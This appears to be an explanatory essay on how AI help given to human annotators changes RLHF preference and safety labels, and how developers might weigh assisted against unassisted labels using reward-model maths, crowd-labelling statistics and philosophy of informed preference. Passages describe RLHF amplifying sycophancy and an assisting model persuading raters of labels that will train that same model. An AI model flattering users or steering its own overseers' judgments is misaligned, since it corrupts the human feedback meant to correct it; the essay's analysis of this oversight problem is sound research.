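# Weighing AI-assisted against unassisted annotators when their labels disagree

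## How AI help enters human labelling, and why it produces conflicting labels

People who rate the output of AI systems supply much of the data that developers use to train and test those systems. A rater, or annotator, reads what a model has produced and records a judgment, called a label, such as that one answer is better than another, that a message gives away a private detail, or that a claim is false. Some raters now get help from a second AI system, which may suggest an answer, criticise the output or look up evidence. A label is assisted if the rater saw such help before giving it, and unassisted otherwise. Assisted and unassisted labels for the same item often differ, and a developer who has both must decide which one to use.

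### How raters make a label

The most common kind of label is the preference label, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) defines as a rater's record of which of two model outputs is preferred. The work can be quick. *PADMÉ* (2026) reprints the instructions for people who compared two conversations with an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as looking up records or sending messages. Raters judged the conversations on only one named criterion, even if the one they chose had failed at its task. They clicked a side and gave their confidence as 0, 50 or 100. They could click buttons to see the agent's tools and the policy it had to follow, but the instructions said that most pairs did not require this and told raters, "Use your best judgment, but it might hurt to think too much."

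A safety label is a judgment of whether an output or action is harmful, deceptive or against a stated rule. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected safety labels and preferences together. Raters read a short story, a user's instruction and two versions of the message an agent would send. They marked whether each version leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed, then chose the better version and explained why. The 599 raters produced 3,516 such annotations on 1,350 pairs.

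Raters label under instructions that reflect the developer's views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran the labelling for InstructGPT, which it trained on human preferences in 2022. The researchers wrote the guidelines, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement.

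### How labels become behaviour

Preference labels feed a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores have to reproduce the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

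The developer then trains the main model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a large change in the model's behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief, the model can either agree or correct it, and 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the starting model agreed 30% of the time and β, which sets how strongly training favours reward, is 5, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.6, and the new model agrees about 76% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*,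 prove that under this idealised training a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's replies, where r is the reward. The behaviour's frequency changes little if the starting model nearly always or nearly never behaves that way.

Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on their raters' preferences and leak labels, but left out the labels for missing information, which were too sparse to learn from. Three small agents trained against this model leaked much less, but they left out needed information more often, in 59 to 62% of replies, up from 41 to 53% before training.

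People also use labels to evaluate models and AI judges. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, researchers had 50 people score a set of scenarios, then checked an AI judge against those scores. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human averages, so the researchers made it the main judge for the large-scale evaluation. If those raters had shared a bias, a judge that matched them would have carried it into every later score. Beck (2025) points out in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation on labelling, that when the training and test data contain the same kind of error, performance metrics cannot detect it. A systematic effect of AI help on labels therefore matters more than its size on any one item might suggest.

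### Why developers offer help, and in what forms

AI help enters human labelling mainly because unaided people are becoming less able to check AI output. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler and harder for raters to spot. One example is a short program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks that the file's path begins with those letters, which looks right but also allows files in a folder named "/safedir_private". A model trained to find bugs pointed this out. In fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that individual raters from an online pool judged 75.1% of AI-written sentences correctly, while an AI system with a search engine judged 87.7% correctly.

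Researchers call the wider problem of how people can keep supervising AI systems that surpass them at a task scalable oversight, or amplified oversight. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a Google DeepMind scientist, contrasts this problem with standard alignment work, which assumes that people can more or less evaluate what a model does.

AI suggestions don't always make annotators faster, which weakens speed as a reason for using them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations. On the main dataset, raters without suggestions spent about 54 seconds on each item, while raters with suggestions spent between 66 and 91 seconds. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain part of the difference, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time.

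The help itself comes in several forms:

- A suggested answer, which is the assistant's own verdict on the question the rater has to answer. Schroeder and colleagues listed suggested tags under the text for some raters, and for others highlighted them in advance on the answer form.
- A critique, a model-written statement of what is wrong with the output. The warning about "/safedir" is one.
- Search results and quotations, with or without the assistant's reasoning about them.
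- Several candidate answers, with the choice among them left to the rater.
- Arguments for both sides. In one set-up, Jain and colleagues showed raters a case that a sentence was accurate next to a case that it was inaccurate.
- A finished subtask. The assistant might split a long sentence into separate claims, or list which facts appear in one message and are missing from the other.

Working projects mix these kinds of AI help freely. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters could consult search engines and a long list of leading language models. For many factual items, a model had marked each response correct or incorrect before the rater began. The protocol forbade raters to rely entirely on the models and left the final judgment to the raters, and Liu and colleagues still call the result "human annotation". The protocol seems to have helped: reward models improved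 by 3.2 points when raters followed it in full, against 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two replies. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters saw an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the same model whose training their labels would guide. So a dataset described by its makers as human-labelled may consist largely of assisted labels, and a buyer or reader would have to read the annotation protocol to find out.

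### Three conflicts

Conflicts between assisted and unassisted labels look quite different depending on the item. Three invented cases cover most of the range.

In one example, a user asks about the origin of the smallpox vaccine, and raters compare two replies. One is fluent and detailed but dates Edward Jenner's first test to 1769. The other is plainer and has no errors. Raters without help mostly prefer the fluent reply, while those who have read a critique saying the test took place in 1796 prefer the plain one.

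In another example, an agent assigned to free disk space proposes deleting a folder of customer backups. Unassisted raters label the plan unsafe. Assisted raters read in an AI summary that the agent's log shows a complete second copy on another server, and they label the plan safe. The log is hundreds of pages long, and hardly anyone opens it.

The last case is a pair of consoling replies to a woman whose father died a week ago. The first offers only sympathy. The second offers briefer sympathy and then helps with the funeral. Unassisted raters find the first reply kinder, but raters who see the assistant's comment that it leaves her alone with everything she has to do find the second kinder.

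### Why the two labels differ

The most welcome cause of disagreement is new information. The unassisted raters didn't know Jenner's date or didn't think to check it, and a rater who has it has good reason to judge the fluent reply worse. If a second copy of the backups exists, that would be the same kind of information.

That condition matters because an assistant can persuade a rater by sounding sure, or just by answering first, whether or not it is right. Psychologists call one form of this anchoring, a pull towards the first answer shown that is stronger than the evidence warrants. OpenAI acknowledges that its bug-finding model sometimes reports bugs that are not there, and that raters sometimes mislabel code as a result. Nobody can tell from the label alone whether a rater checked the agent's log or trusted the summary.

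Help also changes where raters look and how hard they work. A critique of the third paragraph draws attention there, perhaps away from the ninth. Beck gave people ready-made answers, described as AI-generated, and asked them to fix the mistakes. They corrected fewer when flagging an error meant typing in the right value, which made disagreeing take more effort although the evidence was the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes more broadly, as a plausible and testable hypothesis, that working conditions can systematically shift a rater's state and that this shift then affects the labels. If the hypothesis holds, assisted and unassisted raters could label differently even where nobody takes the assistant's advice.

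In the consoling replies, the assistant has instead changed the question. "Which is kinder?" can mean which reply shows more feeling or which does more for her, and the note pushes raters towards the second reading. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often form preferences on the spot from the cues in front of them, and that they read identical questions differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They did not study AI help, but if context shapes preferences this easily, an assistant's remark should have a strong influence. The backup plan has a milder version of the problem, since "unsafe" might mean that the plan could lose data or that it breaks a rule about deleting without permission.

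One critique can do all of this at once, and the label does not record which part did the work.

Raters also disagree when they all have the same help. In the finished dataset of Tamber and colleagues, where everyone worked under the same conditions, two raters of the same pair agreed on the preference 78.1% of the time and on leaks 78.4% of the time. Schroeder and colleagues found only low to medium agreement among raters with no assistance. Beck found that people who labelled hate speech became slightly less likely to flag a statement as the session went on. A raw count of conflicts therefore overstates the effect of the help. If raters under the same conditions disagree on 22% of items, and assisted raters disagree with unassisted ones on 30%, the help has to account for only the remaining 8 points. In a study by Liu and colleagues, raters working without language models matched the project's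 reference labels on 81% of objective items and 76% of subjective ones. Raters had made those reference labels with AI tools available, so the gap measures conflict between the two kinds of label, including some ordinary variation, rather than the error rate of unassisted raters.

Some of these judgments are also loosely held. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two AI replies, then secretly showed them the reply they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials. The page no longer displayed the two replies side by side, so this shows poor memory for a choice more than a readiness to change it. Still, an assistant's comment could probably change preferences like these. Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels on close calls, where AI help presumably changes the most minds. Reversing the 30% of labels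 with the narrowest margins flipped 40% of a small reward model's preferences, compared with 23% when the clearest labels were reversed instead.

### Different people, or one person twice

One of two ways to observe the effect of help is to keep each rater to a single condition. Jain and colleagues did this with ten groups of raters and ten set-ups, one of them without any help, and Schroeder and colleagues also used this design. The assistant cannot influence the unassisted labels, because those raters never see its output. But any single conflict is between two different people, who might have disagreed anyway, so the effect of the help appears only in averages over many items. Timing also matters, since unassisted raters in the study by Jain and colleagues scored 75.1% in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, after practice. A developer who compares last year's unassisted labels with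 this year's assisted ones could easily mistake such an improvement for a benefit of the assistant.

Tamber and colleagues had each rater submit labels, a preference and a written explanation before seeing an AI-generated list of what each message contained. The list contained no judgement about privacy or relevance. Raters could then revise their answers before saving them, so the saved answers are, strictly, assisted labels. Comparing each rater's answers before and after seeing the list removes the differences between people and shows exactly which answers changed. But someone who has just defended an answer in writing may be slower to give it up than someone who had help from the start. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. People can also change their answers simply because they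 look again, so the design needs a comparison group who reconsider their labels without seeing anything new.

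## What the label is meant to measure: facts, rules or preferences

Comparing a rater's labels before and after AI help shows which ones changed, but not whether they improved. That depends on what the developer wants the label to measure. For the two replies about the smallpox vaccine, the label is meant to measure a fact, namely when Jenner ran the test. For the plan to delete a folder of backups, it may be meant to measure how a written rule applies, such as one against deleting customer data without permission. For the two consoling replies, it is meant to measure what some person or group thinks of them. The same help can make a label a better measure of one of these and a worse measure of another.

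### One true answer and fallible raters

Statisticians have long treated conflicting labels as imperfect readings of a single true answer. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979. It estimates the true answers and each rater's reliability together. Chew, Eckman and colleagues count it among the seminal models of crowd labelling in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026).

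The method describes each rater i by a table of probabilities π_i(l | k), the chance that this rater gives label l when the true answer is k. Suppose that a share p(k) of all items has the true answer k, and that, given the true answer, one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Then the labels l_1, l_2, … on an item give

P(true answer is k | labels) ∝ p(k) × π_1(l_1 | k) × π_2(l_2 | k) × …

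Each rater's table is unknown at the start, so the method begins with rough guesses at the true answers, such as the majority votes. It estimates the tables from these guesses, uses the tables to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

One careful rater can outweigh two careless ones under this formula. Suppose half of all plans are unsafe, two raters judge 60% of plans correctly, and a third judges 90% correctly, with each rater equally accurate on safe and unsafe plans. If the two weaker raters call a plan safe and the third calls it unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe are (0.4/0.6)² × (0.9/0.1), or 4 to 1.

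A developer can put assisted and unassisted raters into the same calculation to estimate who is right. The method has no answer key, so it infers each rater's reliability only from how the labels fit together. It assumes that raters' mistakes are unrelated, and a shared assistant breaks that assumption. If most raters have copied the same wrong suggestion, they will look reliable and the few who resisted it will look careless. The method also produces a "true" answer when the question is one of taste. If most people find one consoling reply kinder, those who disagree are scored as worse raters.

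### Disagreement as information

Over the past decade many researchers have come to treat some disagreement as information. Aroyo and Welty proposed in 2015 that the spread of labels across a crowd is worth knowing in itself, and called this crowd truth. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) explains that comparing a model's label with the spread gives an estimate of how acceptable users would find that label, and describes ways to train models on the spread. Davani and colleagues modelled each rater separately instead of merging the labels first, and their models predicted even the merged label better than standard models did. Gordon and colleagues built "jury learning", which requires the user to specify the social characteristics of a group of raters and then predicts how that group would judge a piece of content.

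In 2022, Plank named disagreement that comes from real ambiguity or from differences between people "human label variation". The term excludes mistakes such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck") because it expresses the plurality of human values. They cite the DICES safety dataset, for which Aroyo and colleagues (2023) hired a wide range of raters so that researchers could study how safety verdicts vary with background. They also cite an analysis of two preference datasets by Zhang and colleagues, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If other preference data are similar, a majority vote on a contested pair usually discards somebody's actual opinion.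 Whether every such opinion deserves protection is a moral question.

Such opinions also depend on the question format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 raters judge 720 pairs of AI replies in two ways: scoring each reply on its own, and choosing between the two. A rater's choice matched the same rater's scores only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer. Most pairs that divided raters in one format did not divide them in the other. Ordinary inconsistency probably explains part of the mismatch, but if a change of format can move labels this much, an assistant's comment on the screen could too.

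Chew and colleagues fit both views of disagreement into one model. With a single truth, the judgment of rater i on item j on occasion t is, on an underlying scale,

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the true answer, β_j reflects the difficulty of the item, ρ_i the rater's lasting tendencies, and σ_ijt passing states such as tiredness. To allow each rater a personal truth, they replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in how that rater interprets the item. AI help could act on several of these terms. It might make a hard item easier (β), or catch a lapse of attention (σ), and in both cases the label becomes a better reading of the same thing. If it changes how the rater interprets the item (δ), the label becomes a reading of something else.

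Chew and colleagues tried the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and had explained why. Two months later, the raters reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the error rate varied mostly from item to item. When they counted only the answers that raters rejected on reviewing their own work, it hardly varied by item and depended heavily on the rater. Four raters are too few to generalize from, though *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also finds personal patterns in these data, both in how often each rater uses each label and in which raters agree. Still, the choice of standard changed where the errors seemed to lie. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025)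 argues against deciding in advance that disagreement is all error or all information, and that seems wise.

### Telling the targets apart

Factual questions are the easiest to recognise. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often a name appears in a document. If two raters report different counts, at least one is wrong, and anything that helps them count is welcome. The date of Jenner's test is also a factual question, though the answer is harder to find.

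Rules need more care, because people often answer a question about a rule by consulting their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed 74% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second group was asked whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" and was given detailed guidelines. Its members agreed 94% of the time, or 0.78 beyond chance. The third group was asked about the criteria too, but got only a short definition. Its agreement beyond chance was 0.15, no better than that of the group asked for opinions. So raters given a one-line rule may appear to be applying it when they are giving their own opinions. Raters can also apply rules when they are thought to be giving opinions.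 The InstructGPT raters' labels are called human preferences, but the raters worked from guidelines, so they must have chosen many of the labels by applying OpenAI's rules.

If an assistant lists the relevant facts and a rule is then applied to them mechanically, the labels may not match those of people who judge directly whether the rule was broken. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found such a difference between two groups of people in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote four simple codes, such as a policy on school meals and a pet policy for an apartment building. For each of 2,000 images or texts per code, 20 people said whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content, and 20 others read the code and said whether the item broke it. Any one of the features was enough for a violation, so the two sets of answers should have matched, but the people who judged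 the rule directly found fewer violations. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Telling the first group what the judgment was about, such as whether a meal was wholesome, did not remove the difference. Models trained on the factual labels also labelled more items as violations than people did.

Balagopalan and colleagues take the direct judgments as the standard, which is right if the developer wants a model that enforces rules as people would. A developer who wants the rule enforced as written could reasonably prefer the stricter labels, since some of the leniency in the direct judgments may come from a reluctance to accuse. A rater who checks off facts on an assistant's list is doing a different task from one who judges the violation, so the developer has to choose between the tasks before comparing the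 labels.

The backup plan shows how true information can make a rule-based label worse. If the second copy really exists and the rule forbids plans that risk losing customer data, "safe" is probably the right label. But the copy is irrelevant to a rule against deleting customer data without permission, and a rater who changes the label to "safe" after reading about it has misapplied that rule. Measuring the assistant's factual accuracy would not reveal this mistake, because the information about the copy was true.

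When a label is meant to measure people's views, the developer has to specify whose. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at women journalists, and a survey that collected 641 people's opinions of 15 texts. Most datasets have only a handful of raters per item, too few to represent a population. The conditions under which people judge are also part of what the label is meant to measure. Users will usually read a reply without an assistant's commentary, so the unassisted label plausibly shows how they will receive it.

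Many preference labels mix these targets. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, notes that "better or worse" has both factual and value-laden parts. A rater who prefers the plain vaccine reply has judged both that the other reply gets a date wrong and that a wrong date matters more than dull prose. AI help with the date informs only the factual judgment. A developer could ask separately which reply is accurate and which is better, much as Tamber and colleagues asked about leaks before preferences, and then accept the assisted answer to the first question and the unassisted answer to the second.

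### When help makes raters agree

Help often reduces disagreement among raters, but that doesn't show that their labels are better. Suppose 60% of raters choose reply A without help and 90% choose it with help. If this is a question of fact and A is correct, accuracy has risen from 60% to 90%. If B is correct, it has fallen from 40% to 10%. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence of which reply is right.

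When raters apply a rule, agreement is part of the aim, since the developer wants everyone to use the same standard. But raters can agree on a bad standard. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked hard to get raters to agree on how violent television programmes were. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If assisted raters agree on how to read a rule, its writers should check a sample of the labels before anyone counts the agreement as success.

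When labels record people's views, narrowing the disagreement between annotators may lose information. If assistance turns a 60–40 split into a 90–10 split, the apparent difference in quality, measured as the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model, rises from about 0.41 to about 2.2, more than a fivefold increase. A model trained on the assisted labels would treat a matter on which people are divided as nearly settled. The assistant may also estimate poorly how divided people are, even if it correctly predicts the most common answer. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that pattern for judgments of emotion.

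However, a narrower range of opinion is not always a loss. If 30% of raters changed their minds because they realized they had misread the user's message, the original disagreement came partly from misreading. A defender of assisted labels would argue that informed views are the ones worth measuring.

### The argument for informed judgment

That defence has three premises:

- P1: A label should record what the rater would judge with the relevant information.
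- P2: AI assistance supplies that information.
- P3: Assistance changes the judgment in no other way.

If all three are true, the assisted label is the one the unassisted rater was trying to give, and it should prevail. This argument does not depend on measuring who is right more often, and it applies to preferences as well as facts.

P1 is hard to dispute for facts. For rules it holds if "relevant" means relevant under the rule, which excludes the second copy in one version of the backup case. For preferences it needs support, and the best-known support comes from philosophy. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If Lonnie fully understood his body and situation, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, what is good for people is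 roughly what they would want themselves to seek if they had complete and vivid knowledge and reasoned without error. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly suggests defining alignment by the answer people would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their biases.

In Railton's account, the informed Lonnie says what he would want if he were in the actual Lonnie's position, which can differ from what he wants for himself. For instance, he has no use for more information, but the actual Lonnie needs it badly. Similarly, a rater who has read the assistant's notes on Jenner may find a reply's patient explanation tedious, even though it is just what the user needs. P1 therefore has to mean an informed judgment about what serves the user, and raters may need a reminder to judge replies that way.

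*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that full-information accounts are unworkable. A review by Norlin (1995) sets out two objections that Rosati made the same year. The first is that people may not care what their ideal advisers want. A blunt person's adviser needs empathy to understand how the person's remarks hurt friends, but the blunt person may have none and so have no reason to be moved by the advice. The second is that the ideal adviser may be impossible. Someone able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from the inside would have no settled character on which to base a preference for either.

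Norlin replies that these objections apply only to accounts that demand full information. An account based on what people would want if they knew all that they are capable of knowing might satisfy Rosati. This reply works well for labelling, because the rater compares two short texts rather than two lives and can easily check a date or a line from a log. The objection about caring still partly applies. An assistant might lead a rater to judge the consoling replies by a standard the rater does not hold, such as practical usefulness, and the label would then be informed in some sense but not the rater's own.

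P1 also doesn't specify what kind of improvement to imagine. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several candidates, including access to all the relevant information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the end point of a process of argument, and the removal of biases. These could lead the same rater to different answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* doubts whether reflection would lead people to a well-defined answer, and expects some disagreement to remain even after it. P1 is therefore safest when "informed" means having a small, specific piece of information, and gets weaker the closer it comes to meaning a thorough change of outlook.

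P2 can fail even if the assistant never states a falsehood. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an imaginary debate between two AI systems about whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. One points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after the first point would choose wrongly based on true and relevant information. A critique that lists only the faults of one reply leaves a rater in the same position.

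The assistant may also have information that it cannot pass on. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what an informed self could reasonably want for a person depends on what it could reliably convey to that person. In the backup case, a rater who reads the summary but never opens the log learns only that an assistant reported a second copy, not that one exists. The summary is still useful, since people rely on reports all the time, but it deserves only as much confidence as the assistant's record on such claims supports. If the log can't be checked, P2 depends on that record.

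P3 is the weakest premise. Railton warns in a footnote that giving a person the information needed to find out his real interests "may perturb his psychology" and so change what one wanted to observe. He thinks measuring people's interests requires a theory of such disturbances. Even small changes that carry no information can affect labels. Beck found that raters labelled hate speech differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. A paragraph of fluent criticism would probably also influence raters in ways that don't depend on the facts in it.

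A defender can answer that raters working alone also respond to length, confidence and polish, and that an assistant may counteract some of that. This is a good reply, and it means that the unassisted label isn't automatically better if P3 fails. But it also turns P3 into the claim that help corrects more judgments than it distorts. That claim is about particular assistants, raters and tasks, and only measurement can support it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* guesses that in debate, arguments would improve the judgments of people above some level of ability and magnify the biases of people below it. If so, the same assistant could deserve trust with one group of raters and not with another.

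### Information or influence

To repair P3, we would like to separate the information in a piece of help from its other effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives precise terms for part of this. In it, θ is a person's state of mind, including beliefs, preferences and emotions, and each state has its own reward function R_θ, which scores outcomes as the person in that state would. An AI system influences someone if θ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. In a labelling project, the unassisted label serves as this do-nothing baseline.

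By this definition, telling a rater the date of Jenner's test and flattering the rater both count as influence. The definition can be used to detect an effect but not to judge whether it is good, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that the mathematics alone could settle that. In their main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material, which he never wants to see before he is converted but always wants to see afterwards. If the same numbers are given a different story, the influence can look like an improvement.

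They compare eight rules for deciding which state of mind should count, and find faults in all of them. Always preferring the assisted label resembles their "final reward" rule, which judges everything by the person's state of mind at the end. They warn that this rule counts any way of persuading the person as success, and they regard ordinary RLHF as close to it. The danger is greatest when the labels will train the same model that writes the notes. Always preferring the unassisted label resembles judging by the person's initial state of mind, which can entrench a view they would have had good reason to give up.

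Their own proposal is to allow influence only if it is unambiguously desirable. Writing EU_θ(π) for how well the system's behaviour π turns out on average as scored by R_θ, and π_0 for doing nothing, the condition is

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_0) for every state of mind θ that the person could reach.

For labels, a rough equivalent is to accept a change only if the rater would approve of it from both their earlier and later points of view. The vaccine label passes easily, because someone who preferred the fluent reply without knowing about the error would presumably want to hear about it. But Carroll and colleagues find that in some of their examples, including Bob's, only doing nothing meets the condition. A labelling project that applied it strictly would discard some real improvements in judgment.

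In the example of the consoling replies, suppose first that the woman's message ends by asking what she has to arrange before Thursday's funeral, and that the rater missed this. The assistant quotes the sentence, and the rater switches to the reply that helps with the funeral. The rater has corrected a misreading. Anyone can check that the sentence is in the message, and the rater's original idea of kindness favours the new choice once it is applied to what the woman actually wrote. All three premises look sound, so the assisted label should prevail.

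In the original case, the assistant only comments that the sympathetic reply leaves her alone with everything she has to do. The rater had already read both replies and knew that the sympathetic one offered no practical help, so the comment adds no new fact and only describes a known one in words that make the reply sound cold. Another assistant could just as fairly have written that the practical reply hurries her past her grief to the paperwork. Railton describes people who suspect that they have "been captivated by a few salient features" of something they want, and a rater who has read only one of these comments has reason to suspect the same.

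People often learn from redescription. A friend who remarks that practical help is a form of kindness may improve someone's understanding of kindness without reporting a single fact, and a rule that discarded every label changed by a redescription would also discard such insights. But an insight should hold up against the opposite comment. To test this, a developer could show one comment to half the raters and the rival comment to the other half, or show everyone both comments in random order. If most raters choose the practical reply whichever comment they read, the comments have probably helped them notice something they care about. If their choices follow the comment, the labels mostly measure the comments' influence. Asking the same raters again some weeks later, without comments, would show whether they held the new view without prompting.

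Even a stable, considered preference might not be what the developer needs. The woman will read the reply a week after her father's death, with no commentary and probably little patience for reflection. If the aim is to comfort people like her, recently bereaved people are better judges than either assisted or unassisted raters. If they disagree, the developer can record the disagreement. Xu and colleagues point out that courts do something similar when they issue one binding ruling and publish the dissents with it.

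## Calculating which label is more likely to be right

A developer can check answers to factual questions, and to questions about applying a rule if the rule's writers agree on how to read it. For these items, an expert, an answer key or a later outcome can supply a reference label, which is the answer treated as correct when scoring raters. With reference labels for a sample of items, the developer can count how often the assisted and unassisted annotators are each right when they disagree.

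### Gains, losses and the odds in a conflict

Let g be the share of all items where the assisted label is right and the unassisted label is wrong (assistance gains), and let l be the share where the reverse is true (assistance losses). On all other items, both labels are right or both are wrong, so these items add equally to both accuracies. Assisted accuracy minus unassisted accuracy therefore equals g − l.

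Whenever only one of two conflicting labels is right, the conflict is either a gain or a loss. The assisted label wins a share g/(g + l) of these conflicts. Since g is half of (g + l) plus half of (g − l),

g/(g + l) = 1/2 + (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) / (2(g + l)).

If there are only two possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", exactly one annotator is right whenever they disagree. With more options, both can be wrong, and then neither label should prevail.

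Under the formula, a small average advantage is weak evidence about which label is right in a single conflict when conflicts are common. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Their accuracy, measured against a panel of five experts, averaged 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Suppose both kinds of label on the same X-rays had these accuracies. If they conflicted on 2% of findings, the assisted label would be right in 63% of conflicts. If they conflicted on 10%, it would be right in 52.6%.

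Based on the two accuracies alone, the assisted label could be right in anywhere from 51% to 100% of conflicts. The figure is 51% if gains equal the unassisted error rate (9.91%) and losses equal the assisted error rate (9.39%), which are their maximum values. It is 100% if there are no losses. The change in accuracy averaged half a point, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points across pairs of radiologist and patient. Part of that spread comes from differences between patients, because most of the radiologists read different cases with and without AI.

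*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the guesses and explanations of two AI teammates, then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, and they kept 98% of their right first answers. They therefore lost a right answer on about 0.9% of questions and gained one on about 39.8%. When the first and final answers differed and one of them was right, it was the final answer 98% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right only 59.4% of the time, but on about half the questions the players had no first answer or little confidence in it, so they often had no right answer to lose. They also became better at picking the right AI teammate when the two disagreed.

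### Splitting the change by whether the model is right

An average can also hide a large harm. Let a be the model's own accuracy, that is, the share of items on which it is right. Let Δ1 be the rise in human accuracy on those items when raters have help, and Δ0 the fall in human accuracy on the items where the model is wrong. Overall human accuracy is the average of the two groups, weighted by their sizes, so help changes it by

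a·Δ1 − (1 − a)·Δ0.

Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of dates, and its help raises raters' accuracy by 5 points on those dates but lowers it by 40 points on the rest. Overall accuracy rises by half a point (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40), even though raters have become much worse at noticing the assistant's mistakes.

The formula also shows that help raises overall accuracy only if a is greater than Δ0/(Δ0 + Δ1), which is 89% in this example. If the assistant were slightly worse and the raters responded to it in the same way, they would do better without it.

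### A test on eight oversight tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured these quantities using 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The largest covers cultural knowledge. In others, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message is deceptive, whether an agent is secretly doing something it shouldn't, and which of two replies a user preferred. The rest cover reasoning puzzles, questions that need a web search, and fairness questions drawn from legislation and medical sources.

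Three people labelled each item under each of three conditions, and the most common answer became the committee label for that condition. One condition had no AI help. In another, called Top-N, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence in them, so that raters would not simply choose the one with the highest confidence.

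The remaining condition was subtask delegation with Gemini 3 Flash. The model split the task into smaller questions and answered each one several times, using the share of matching answers as its confidence. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which raters could edit, and left the other questions for raters to answer. It then either split the unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final response for raters to review.

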